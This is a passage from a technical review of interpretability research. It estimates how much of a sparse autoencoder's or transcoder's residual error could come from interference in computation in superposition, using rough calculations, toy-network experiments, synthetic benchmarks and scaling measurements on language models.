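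When a layer does cancel interference, a transcoder has trouble reproducing the small corrections because its latents have their own thresholds, which let it ignore noise in its input but also keep latents at zero when a feature's reading is small. For example, if an inactive feature has a reading of 0.02, the layer writes $-0.02$, while the corresponding latent stays off and writes nothing. Any corrections that the other latents do not supply end up in the transcoder's residual.

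## Whether a sparse dictionary could represent the interference

A better encoder might catch some of the small corrections that a transcoder's thresholds miss. In principle, a sparse dictionary could represent all of the interference if it were large enough. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation with a single active latent, by placing latents densely in all directions. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, and even a rough version would be far too large to build. In 3,584 dimensions, the width of Google's Gemma 2 9B, capturing 90 percent of the variance of pure noise with one active latent takes a number of latents with nearly 1,800 digits.

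The important questions are therefore how many latents the dictionary needs and how many must be active on each token. The calculations below estimate both using round, invented values, not measurements from a real model. They assume 3,584 dimensions, about 10,000 features with 20 active at a time, and a limit of 60 active latents, similar to the L0 of many published autoencoders.

### Many small errors at once

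Suppose a layer writes each of the 20 active features with size 1, and also leaves a small error along the unit direction of each of 10,000 inactive features. The errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. The active features contribute about 20 to the activation's squared length, and the errors contribute $10{,}000 \times 0.02^2 = 4$. So the errors make up 4/24 of the total, or about 17 percent.

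This sum treats the directions as perpendicular, but they cannot all be. The mistake is small if the directions are spread out evenly. Shi and colleagues note that squared overlaps then average $1/m$ in $m$ dimensions. At this width, the overlaps among the 20 active features typically change their total of 20 by about half a unit.

No single error is large enough to justify using a latent to represent it. A typical error makes up one part in 60,000 of the squared length, and even the largest of the 10,000, at about 0.08, contributes only 0.006. Representing all of them exactly would take thousands of active latents, far more than the 60 allowed.

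The 17 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed size of the errors. A standard deviation of 0.01 gives 5 percent, and 0.04 gives 44 percent. Reading off inactive features is not enough to find the right value, because storage overlap also affects those readings. With 20 active features in 3,584 dimensions, overlap alone gives them a standard deviation of about 0.075, even if the activation is an exact sparse sum with no errors.

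Hänni and colleagues suggest that autoencoders should use activation functions that set every reading smaller than some $\varepsilon$ to zero, because they expect networks to tolerate errors of that size. If a layer has written these errors into the activation, such an encoder leaves them in the residual.

### One latent for each pair

Real interference is a fixed function of the active features and is not independent from one feature to the next, so a dictionary could in principle represent it. If all features are Boolean and interact only in pairs, each pair of active features adds one fixed vector to the layer's output. A dictionary with a latent for each of these vectors would then reconstruct the output exactly.

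Ten thousand features form about 50 million pairs. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained, on GPT-4, had 16 million latents. With one latent per pair and a width of 3,584, the decoder would contain about 180 billion numbers, roughly twenty times the parameter count of Gemma 2 9B. The dictionary would also not be very sparse, because the 190 pairs among 20 active features would raise L0 from 20 to 210.

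A dictionary could save space by leaving out the many pairs of features that rarely occur together in text. A modest share of the pairs may account for most of the interactions. But the pairs that remain are the ones that tend to be active, so leaving out the rare ones shrinks the dictionary much more than it lowers L0.

If three features can interact jointly, the dictionary would need even more latents, because there are another 167 billion triples. If features are independent and each is active on 0.2 percent of tokens, a given pair occurs about once in 250,000 tokens and a given triple about once in 125 million. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens, so most of the latents for triples would count as dead.

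Even the interaction between two features is hard to represent when the features are graded. When two features make contributions of opposite sign to a ReLU neuron without a bias, the interaction is as large as the smaller contribution. Doubling one feature therefore changes the interaction at some neurons but not at others. This changes the direction of the interaction vector, so one latent with a fixed direction cannot represent it.

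### How much of a layer's output is interaction

The amount of interaction is easiest to calculate for a layer with random weights. Let each neuron's input $Z$ be the sum of many small, independent Gaussian contributions, one per feature, with mean zero and total variance 1. The neuron applies a ReLU without a bias. Its output has variance

$$\text{Var}\big(\text{ReLU}(Z)\big) = \frac12 - \frac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.341$$

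The best linear approximation to the output is $Z/2$ plus a constant, which has variance $\tfrac14$. A dictionary can represent this part with one direction per feature. The remaining 0.091, or 27 percent of the output's variance, depends on combinations of features.

*Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) uses an expansion of the ReLU that divides this 27 percent further:

$$\text{ReLU}(Z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} + \frac{Z}{2} + \frac{Z^2 - 1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} + \dots$$

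For Gaussian inputs the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The quadratic term has variance $1/(4\pi)$, or 23 percent of the total. Since $Z$ is a sum of many small contributions, $Z^2 - 1$ consists almost entirely of products of two different features. Pairs therefore account for most of the interaction in this layer, and groups of four or more features account for the last 3 percent of the total variance.

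The 27 percent is smaller than the interaction term defined earlier, which subtracts the output that each feature produces alone. A dictionary can instead give each feature the contribution that fits best on average, and the 27 percent is what remains after that.

The nonlinear share depends strongly on the neuron's bias. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives the coefficients for any bias. If the bias is one standard deviation below zero, the neuron is active on 16 percent of inputs and the nonlinear share rises to 63 percent, with 43 points from pairs and 20 from larger groups. If the bias is one standard deviation above zero, the nonlinear share is 6 percent. Rarely active neurons, which are common in the constructions for computing ANDs, therefore produce more interaction relative to their output.

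These percentages do not estimate interference in a trained model, because the interaction includes any useful computation the layer does, and training may have arranged the weights to keep unwanted terms small. They are also percentages of one layer's output, so the share of the residual stream would usually be lower.

### Fitting a dictionary to noise

Without latents for the individual errors or pairs, a dictionary must approximate interference with whatever directions it has. The hardest case is pure Gaussian noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction. Among $n$ random directions in $m$ dimensions, the one that best matches a noise vector captures a fraction of about $2 \ln n / m$ of its squared length. *Sparse Regression Codes* (2019), on a method of data compression, applies this step repeatedly, each time to what the previous steps have left over. After $k$ steps the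 unexplained fraction is about

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2k \ln n}{m}\right) = n^{-2k/m}$$

In 3,584 dimensions, this formula predicts that 60 latents can explain 28 percent of the noise when chosen from 16,000 and 37 percent when chosen from a million. These estimates are slightly too high. A given set of 60 directions captures 60/3,584 of the noise on average, or 1.7 percent. Counting all the possible sets shows that even the best one will typically capture no more than about 25 percent with the smaller dictionary and 35 percent with the larger one.

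This cap holds for any dictionary of the given size, with any encoder. Choosing directions one at a time is not the main limitation either. *Lossy Compression via Sparse Linear Regression* (Venkataramanan, Sarkar and Tatikonda, 2012) proves that a procedure of this kind reaches the theoretical optimum for Gaussian data as the dimension grows.

Increasing the dictionary from 16,000 latents to a million raises the share of noise explained by only about ten percentage points. Explaining 90 percent of the noise with 60 active latents would require a dictionary of roughly $10^{30}$ latents. With the 16,000-latent dictionary, it would require at least 600 active latents.

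The 10,000 small errors from the first calculation add up to roughly this kind of noise, because there are far more of them than dimensions. If a dictionary of 16,000 latents uses 20 of its active latents for the true features, the remaining 40 can recover about a fifth of the errors' squared length, which would lower the FVU from 17 percent to about 14.

In a related experiment, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32 active latents on random Gaussian data in 768 dimensions. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the dictionary size, so doubling the dictionary reduced the error by less than 3 percent. On activations from GPT-2 small, a language model of similar width, the exponent was about $-0.26$, and each doubling reduced the error by about 16 percent. Most of what those autoencoders learned from GPT-2 was therefore much more structured than noise.

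The settings differ from those in the calculation above, so the exponents are not directly comparable. For 32 latents in 768 dimensions, the formula predicts an exponent of $-0.083$, twice the measured one. A likely reason is that a trained encoder chooses all its latents in one pass, while the formula assumes a new search after each choice. For 60 latents in 3,584 dimensions, the formula predicts an exponent of $-0.033$.

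An error that falls as $n^{-0.04}$ drops by only 15 percent when the dictionary grows 64-fold, so it would be hard to distinguish from a constant in a scaling curve. Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise of this kind could explain why their curves fit better with a constant error term, but the experiment does not show that GPT-2's activations contain such noise.

### The cost at fixed sparsity

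Unlike Gaussian noise, interference repeats whenever the same features are active, but a fixed number of active latents limits how much this helps a dictionary represent it. Suppose the interaction vector is a sum of 190 perpendicular terms of equal size, one for each pair of active features, and the dictionary has a latent for every possible pair. If the dictionary uses all 60 active latents on these terms, it explains 60/190 of the interaction, or 32 percent. A dictionary of a million latents could explain about the same share of Gaussian noise.

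Pair latents are worthwhile when a few interactions are much larger than the rest. If ten pairs made up 80 percent of the interaction, ten additional latents would represent that share. The number of additional latents needed therefore depends on how evenly interference is spread over the active pairs, which is unknown for language models.

If interference consists of many small terms of similar size, a dictionary cannot represent most of it without a large increase in L0 or an astronomical increase in the number of latents. This claim is weaker for interference concentrated in a few frequent interactions, because a larger dictionary can learn those like any other feature.

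Another reason the dictionary needs so many extra latents is that its decoder is linear. The active features fully determine the interference that a layer produces, so a decoder that passed the 20 feature values through a copy of the layer would reproduce the interference with no extra latents. But that decoder would explain little about the layer, because it contains the whole layer. A more useful nonlinear decoder would have to be simpler than the network and still predict its interference.

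### Why the bound on cross-talk does not settle it

The lower bound on total squared overlap, $d(d-m)/m$, applies to linear readouts of the features, not to the residual of an autoencoder. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance $\sigma^2$, linearly reading out each feature along its own direction gives a total squared error of at least $\sigma^2 d(d-m)/m$.

With 10,000 features in 3,584 dimensions, the bound is about 17,900 $\sigma^2$, so this readout is worse than guessing zero for every feature, which gives an error of 10,000 $\sigma^2$. Shi and colleagues also give the limit for a readout with freely chosen directions, $\sigma^2(d-m)$. Even the best linear readout therefore misses 64 percent of the variance of the feature values, because 3,584 dimensions cannot carry 10,000 independent values.

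Unlike a linear readout, a sparse autoencoder's encoder is nonlinear and can exploit sparsity. Shi and colleagues conclude that connecting the bound to the error left by large dictionaries would require further assumptions and a separate argument for nonlinear recovery.

Bounds for nonlinear decoders exist only for simple models. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) studies a network that compresses sparse features into $m$ dimensions and decodes them by raising each reading to an odd power. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, the decoder cubes each reading, and there are more than $m^3$ features. Compared with guessing zero, the network can reduce the loss by order $pm$ without superposition and by at most order $pm^3$ with it. It can reach the higher order when features are very sparse.

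So a nonlinear decoder can recover far more than a linear one, though it still has limits. But this network performs the opposite task from a sparse autoencoder. It compresses known features into a small space and then estimates their values, while a sparse autoencoder expands a given activation and then approximates it.

### When one circuit's noise is another's feature

An interaction term is not always clearly noise. Hänni and colleagues prove that one can read the AND of every pair of sparse Boolean input features from a sufficiently wide layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias, although nobody designed the layer to compute any of these ANDs.

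The readout for a pair adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign, and subtracts the outputs of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If at most one of the two features is active, the two sums cancel on average. If both are active, neurons with same-sign weights have a larger average output than neurons whose weights partly cancel, so the readout is positive. After rescaling, its error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a layer of $n$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of active features.

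These ANDs are part of the interaction calculated above. At each neuron, the quadratic part of the output contains the product of two features times the product of their weights, and the readout matches the sign of the weight product. The 23 percent of variance due to pairs can therefore be described either as interference or as about 50 million weakly written features, each of which a later layer could read.

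One could call a term a feature if later layers rely on it and interference if they do not. Hänni and colleagues warn that a linear probe, a classifier trained on activations, may detect concepts that the network never uses. They suggest that this could explain why Marks (2024) found that probes can detect the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of concepts in language models. They also argue that even a direction that explains most of the variance in a concept may not be strong evidence that the model uses it.

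This criterion fits the definition of interference as unwanted, but a term's causal effect on later layers does not prove that they use it. Interference can also change a model's output, usually for the worse, and a layer that cancels noise has to respond to the noise to remove it. A better test is whether removing the term makes the model worse at some task on the inputs where it occurs. Removing interference should leave average performance unchanged or even improve it, unless later layers have adjusted to the interference. Some terms would remain ambiguous, such as an AND that helps slightly on a few rare inputs and adds noise on all others.

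An AND that the model doesn't use adds as much to the residual as a used one of the same size and frequency, but the distinction affects how large a complete dictionary needs to be. Hänni and colleagues estimate that a network can compute with a number of features roughly proportional to the square of its width, and they recommend dictionaries that grow at the same rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a width of 3,584 gives about 13 million latents. A dictionary of that size might have a latent for every feature the model uses, but room for only about a quarter of the 50 million pairs. The remaining interactions could stay in the residual even if the dictionary captured everything the model relies on.

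### Correlated features

The first calculation assumed independent errors, but real features are often correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* studies small autoencoders that compress a record of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Words that often occur together help reconstruct one another through the overlap between their directions. For example, "December" contributes to the reading of "Christmas". The directions for the months of the year form a circle.

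The effect is exact for a linear autoencoder whose features vary in no more than $m$ independent ways. The contribution of all other features to the reading of feature $i$ is then

$$\sum_{j \ne i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j = \big(1 - \|w_i\|^2\big) f_i$$

If $\|w_i\|^2$ is 0.4, the feature's own direction supplies 40 percent of its value and the overlaps supply the other 60 percent, so removing the overlaps would make the reading worse. Real text meets the condition only approximately. The nonlinear autoencoders in the study combine this arrangement with a ReLU that removes harmful overlap. The arrangement was more pronounced when the network had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights.

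These networks store features without computing new ones, so the study does not show that interaction terms can also be helpful. But correlations could allow a dictionary to represent such terms with fewer latents. If the 10,000 small errors always lay within the same 40 dimensions, 40 permanently active latents could represent them exactly. A dictionary with a budget of 60 active latents, 20 of them already in use, would then have no residual.

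Correlations also change the total amount of interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the interference between two latents as

$$I_{ij} = (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)\; \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

where $\phi_i$ is a latent's direction and $z_i$ its activation. The second factor combines how often the two latents are active together with how strongly. Two directions that overlap heavily but are never active together have no interference by this measure. A positive $I_{ij}$ means that the two contributions lengthen the reconstruction, and a negative one means that they partly cancel, though neither sign alone shows whether the reconstruction is more accurate. In autoencoders trained on activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, Costa and Tolooshams found that designs with few free parameters reduced the overlap between latents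 that were active together. Designs with more freedom kept more of the overlap, including overlap that lengthened the reconstruction.

The 17 percent is sensitive to the assumption of independence, as the same formula shows. Ten thousand errors form 100 million ordered pairs. If the overlap between two directions, multiplied by the correlation between their errors, averaged just 0.0001, these pairs would add 4 to the squared length and double the errors' contribution. A negative average of the same size would cancel almost all of that contribution. An estimate for a real network therefore requires measuring how the errors vary together, which can be done directly only in networks whose features are already known.

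## Small trained networks and synthetic data with known features

The interference hypothesis assumes that training leads networks to compute in superposition. The theoretical constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. This is easiest to check in small networks trained on artificial tasks, because the experimenter chooses the features and can compare the network with the best solution in which features don't share neurons.

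### The compressed-computation dispute

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most disputed test case, a network with 50 ReLU neurons and 100 input features. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix embeds the features in 1,000 dimensions, the neurons read from this space and write back to it, and a skip connection adds the layer's input to its output. For each feature $x_i$, the network should return $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. The skip connection supplies $x_i$, so the 50 neurons have to compute 100 ReLU functions.

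One neuron can compute one of these functions exactly, so a network that uses each neuron for a single feature can compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the other 50 features. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error than this baseline and handled all 100 features about equally well. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which reused the network to test another interpretability method, interpreted the low loss as a sign that several neurons jointly computed the function for each feature.

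Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the skip connection. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap slightly, with typical inner products of 0.03, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. If the columns of $W$ are the feature directions, the skip connection returns $W^\top W x$ where the task asks for $x$. The neurons must make up the difference, and their real target is

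$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W^\top W$$

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on this target and varied $M$. With $M = 0$ and sparse inputs, the network did no better than the baseline. A network trained with the mixing term fell back to the baseline as soon as they continued training it without the term. Replacing $M$ with a random matrix also improved on the baseline. This improvement grew as the typical size of the matrix entries increased to about 0.03, then shrank at larger sizes.

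A short calculation suggests that mixing helps because, without it, a solution that shares neurons among features can at best match the squared error of ignoring 50 features. Suppose only feature $i$ is active, with a positive value $v$. The output is then $v$ times a fixed vector, and the 100 such vectors form a matrix $B$. Everything passes through 50 neurons, so $B$ has rank at most 50. Without mixing, $B$ should equal the identity matrix, but the squared entries of $I - B$ add up to at least 50 for any matrix of that rank. Ignoring 50 features reaches this minimum exactly.

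With mixing, $B$ should equal $I + M$, which is larger in some directions than in others. The network can keep the 50 directions where it is largest and drop the rest. For an embedding of this size, the minimum falls to about 29, and ignoring the mixing term on negative inputs adds about 10. This fits the finding that the neurons' directions lie mostly among the top 50 singular vectors of $I + M$.

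The explanation is incomplete, since weights that Bhagat and colleagues built from $M$ alone beat the baseline but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars. Even so, the loss advantage no longer counts as evidence that the network computed 100 functions in superposition. Part of what the neurons learned was to cancel errors on the skip connection caused by overlap. This is a small trained example of a noise-cancelling term, although the errors come from storage rather than from an earlier computation.

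### A different loss produces a shared code

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the skip connection, which also removed the mixing term. They also replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones. Each feature was active on 2 percent of inputs. The network trained with squared error again computed half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, the error was nearly the same for all 100 features, and exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 had the same effect.

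In the shared solution, each feature has a codeword of 5 to 7 neurons, which it excites with weights near 0.34, and its weights to all other neurons are near −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output layer reads a feature from roughly the same neurons that encode it. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation values onto the codeword neurons of another, the largest output switched to the second feature for every pair they tried.

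They then built copies with only three adjustable numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the output. A copy that used the trained codewords had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, while the half-the-features baseline had about 28 times. A copy that used randomly generated codewords of equal length had 1.67 times the trained network's loss, which fell to 1.12 times after they rearranged the codewords to reduce overlaps. So which neurons a feature uses hardly matters, as long as it shares few of them with any one other feature.

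The sharing still causes interference. The network returns only about 0.81 of an active feature's true value. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a compromise, because smaller outputs also mean smaller leaks into the outputs of inactive features. Because of the rank limit, when one feature is active at 1, the squared leaks into the other 99 outputs must add up to at least 0.66 on average, which corresponds to a typical leak of at least 0.08 per output before squaring.

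Together with the shortfall of 0.19 in the feature's own output, this gives a total squared error of about 0.69, against an average of 0.50 for the network that drops half the features. The order reverses if the loss uses fourth powers, because equal leaks would then give a total below 0.01, while the network that drops half the features would still average 0.50. So whether a network shares neurons between features can depend entirely on how the loss weights many small errors against a few large ones.

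In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found the same dependence in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. In networks with 200 neurons and 400 features trained on fourth-power error, a linear rule was guaranteed to detect every feature when up to eight were active at once. The guarantee held for up to six active features with an untrained random code, and for only one in networks trained on squared error. On the measure underlying the guarantee, the fourth-power networks' advantage over the random code shrank from 42 percent at 50 neurons to 18 percent at 400.

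Nobody trains language models on the fourth power of feature errors, so this result does not transfer to them directly. The objection based on squared error doesn't transfer either, because the rank limit applies only when the outputs are linear. The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues shared neurons under a squared error, but it ends in another ReLU, which can remove small leaks. In a transformer, the nonlinear units of later layers could also remove them. The toy results make computation in superposition plausible for language models but don't show how common it is.

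### Networks trained on ANDs and on denoising

The theory of computation in superposition is mostly about pairwise ANDs, but networks trained to compute them do not learn the wiring the theory proposes. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a one-layer network with 1,000 neurons on 100 Boolean inputs, three of them active at a time. A linear readout of the neurons had to recover the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs. The loss gave equal weight to three groups of pairs, those with zero, one and two active members, so that the many inactive pairs would not dominate.

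In the theoretical construction each neuron reads a small random subset of the inputs. In the trained network every neuron read every input, with one of two weights. Typical values are 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, assigned apparently at random. For any two inputs the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Newgas works through an example with a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs:

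| Active inputs | Both weights 0.1 | First 0.1, second −0.25 | First −0.25, second 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. A third active input shifts every neuron by 0.1 or −0.25. The readout reduces this interference by averaging over the many neurons in each group. Newgas estimates that the variance of the remaining error grows as the square of the number of active inputs divided by the number of neurons.

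The network learned this dense circuit even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own. With about ten or more active inputs and few neurons, it no longer computed ANDs well and often just added the two inputs, or left its first layer at the random starting weights. The experiment covers only the sharing of neurons, because the inputs are not themselves in superposition. It still weakens any estimate of interference that relies on sparse wiring, because each active feature in the learned circuit disturbs the whole layer.

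Another toy network is trained to remove noise, which is the job of the error-correction layers in the theory. Its input is a long vector in which two or three entries are one and the rest are zero, plus a little random noise, and it must output the clean vector using a single hidden layer. When the hidden layer has more units than there are features, the trained weights take only five distinct values. With about three times as many features as hidden units, the weights still form clusters but scatter irregularly within each one.

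The scatter in the weights probably arises because the loss is lowest when all features have perpendicular directions, but there are too many features for that, so each weight ends up at a different compromise. It does not come from the data, which are perfectly symmetric and effectively unlimited. Having too many features can therefore be enough to give a network random-looking weights. The results are preliminary and cover only the weights, not the activations. If the same happens in larger networks, the resulting interference would probably resemble noise when a dictionary is fitted to it.

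### Dictionaries trained on known directions

Other experiments leave out the network and generate activations directly from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each sample by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the number of features and the sparsity of the data.

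When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance, an FVU of 0.33. One of these, BatchTopK, which sets the number of active latents per batch instead of per sample, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, the ordinary TopK autoencoder, recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, so the other designs failed because of training and not because of the data.

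An autoencoder can explain two thirds of the variance with the wrong directions partly because even random directions can give good reconstruction in this setting. The formula for fitting Gaussian noise predicts that an ideal encoder with 20 active latents out of 3,200 in 100 dimensions could explain about 96 percent of the variance in pure noise using random directions. Good reconstruction is therefore a very weak test of whether the learned directions are correct here. It is a stronger test in a language model, where 60 active latents have to cover thousands of dimensions.

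Korznikov and colleagues also varied the features' frequency, from about 6 percent of samples down to 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly always the most common ones. With these frequencies, the most common 8 percent of features supply about 55 percent of all feature activity, so a dictionary can miss most of the features and still capture most of the activity in an average sample.

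Small residuals can be even less informative when the code is not sparse. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on 64-dimensional sums of 256 possible features, with at most about 8 active on average. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet none of the autoencoders recovered the full set of feature directions. They used between about 75 and 123 active latents per sample, more than the 64 dimensions of the data, so they could fit it almost perfectly without learning the features.

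Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* is larger and more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some form hierarchies, as when a feature for dogs can be active only if a feature for animals is. The recommended autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, because a language model presumably also has more features than any dictionary has latents. The best autoencoder design detected the features with an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised classifiers trained on the same activations. The F1 score penalizes both missed detections and false alarms.

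In the benchmark result most relevant to residuals, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. As the overlap grew, matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one at a time, explained more variance, while the other designs explained less. However, the matching-pursuit latents matched the true features less well.

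The noise formula accounts for this too. For 25 active latents out of 4,096, it predicts that an ideal encoder can explain 24 percent of pure noise in 1,536 dimensions and 80 percent in 256. A powerful encoder can therefore fit noise whether or not its latents are right. This complicates the advice to rule out a weak encoder before blaming a residual on interference. If a stronger encoder shrinks the residual, it may have found better values for real features, or it may have used unrelated latents to fit whatever was left, which in a language model could include interference.

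These data sets contain no interference from computation, because each activation is a sum of fixed directions, in some cases plus a constant, and no nonlinear layer acts on the sum. In the activation model, $\xi$ is therefore zero, and the residual consists only of unlearned features and introduced error. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a "perfect oracle" that has the exact directions and values of the first 4,096 features in *SynthSAEBench*. Its introduced error is also zero, so its residual is exactly the sum of the other 12,288 features.

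These data contain no interference and cannot test the interference hypothesis, but they show that a large residual can arise without it. The FVU was 0.29 to 0.33, similar to the upper limit of 0.35 for the dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, though this may be a coincidence because the settings are so different. The size of a language model's residual is therefore no evidence for interference unless something else rules out missing features and poor training.

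### The missing measurement

The obvious next step is to train a dictionary on a network that is known to compute in superposition and measure how much of the residual is interference. No study seems to have done this, though several come close:

- *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains dictionaries on a transformer whose MLP output is a sum of known vectors, one per active neuron. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the autoencoder's. But the output is an exact sparse sum by design, which excludes the interference in question.
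- *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses autoencoders to recover the features of a toy model and so measure its superposition, not to divide up the residual.
- A toy model in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability reports, has transcoders imitate a network that computes absolute values. They can learn a different mechanism from the network's own.
- *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a Boolean toy network, where the transcoders replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations.

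The last two test whether a dictionary describes the right mechanism. A transcoder could describe the wrong mechanism even with no residual, or the right one despite a large residual.

The two trained circuits above are simple enough for a rough calculation in place of a measurement. In the fourth-power network, each neuron serves about 11 features, each active on 2 percent of inputs. Two features interact at a shared neuron only when their signs differ, which happens at a given neuron on about 1.1 percent of inputs. Ignoring the small weights outside the codewords, these interactions account for about 5 percent of the variance of the neurons' activations, so a dictionary with one perfect latent per feature would have an FVU of about 0.05. This share is roughly proportional to how often features are active, so it would roughly double if each feature were active on 4 percent of inputs.

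A dictionary with 50 more latents, one for each neuron, could remove even this residual. Each interaction changes a single neuron, so these latents would represent every interaction exactly while adding only about half an active latent per input. A network this small and sparse is therefore a poor model of the case that matters for language models, in which many interactions of similar size occur at once.

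In the AND network with three active inputs and the typical weights, a neuron turns on only if its weight is 0.1 for all three. A sum of one fixed direction per active input explains about 73 percent of the activations' variance, pairs of inputs explain another 24 percent, and the triple explains just under 3 percent. A dictionary with latents for only the 100 inputs would have an FVU of 0.27. Adding a latent for each of the 4,950 pairs would lower it to about 0.03. Whether the pairs' 24 percent counts as interference depends on how many of the ANDs the next layer uses. In this task the next layer uses all of them, so only the last 3 percent is interference.

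Both figures assume an ideal dictionary, and the experiments with known directions show how far trained dictionaries can fall short. A trained autoencoder might leave a residual several times larger, with the interference mixed into the introduced error. Without a case where interference's true share of the error is known, researchers cannot check whether a test for interference in language models detects interference or instead responds to missing features and bad encoders.

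The available toy networks also have only one computing layer, so they cannot show whether interference accumulates with depth, whether later layers learn to cancel it, or how well a transcoder reproduces the cancelling terms. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network to test interpretability methods against a known answer, but leave open whether deeper networks would learn anything like the theory's error-correction layers.

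## Measurements of autoencoder residuals in language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers study autoencoder residuals indirectly. They can measure how fast the residual shrinks as dictionaries grow, and test how much of it a simple formula can predict from the original activation. Together, these measurements put a limit on how much of the lasting error could come from interference.

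### A power law plus a constant

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 activations from a point five sixths of the way through the network. They fitted the error of the fully trained autoencoders with

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\, k^{0.26}\, n^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + e^{-1.32}\, k^{-0.085}$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ is the number active on each token. $L$ is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean, so it is an FVU. Gao and colleagues measured it on activations they had rescaled to length 1.

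With 60 active latents, the first term falls as $n^{-0.19}$, so each doubling of the dictionary removes about 12 percent of it. The second term is the error floor, which is about 0.19 for the same number of active latents. For the largest dictionary tested, with 16 million latents, the formula gives a total error of 0.26, and the floor makes up more than 70 percent of it. Raising the number of active latents from 32 to 128 lowers the floor only from 0.20 to 0.18. The law holds only when the number of active latents is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as that number approaches the number of dimensions.

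Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, and they tentatively attribute it to more than pure noise. They suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error on the less structured ones falls more slowly as dictionaries grow. If so, the floor need not be a true constant, because a component with little structure could produce a nearly flat curve.

Interference made of many small terms would behave like such a component, but so would several other things. A scaling curve can't distinguish between them because it shows only the size of the slow part.

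### Predicting the residual from the activation

Engels and colleagues studied the residual vectors themselves, using 329 published autoencoders for three language models: JumpReLU autoencoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and TopK autoencoders from the Llama Scope collection for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. Of the remaining activations, about 247,000 in total, they used 150,000 to fit linear regressions and the rest to test them.

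The first regression predicted the squared length of the residual from the activation. It explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in most layers, but less in the first and last few. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token, the length of the activation or the model's loss, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

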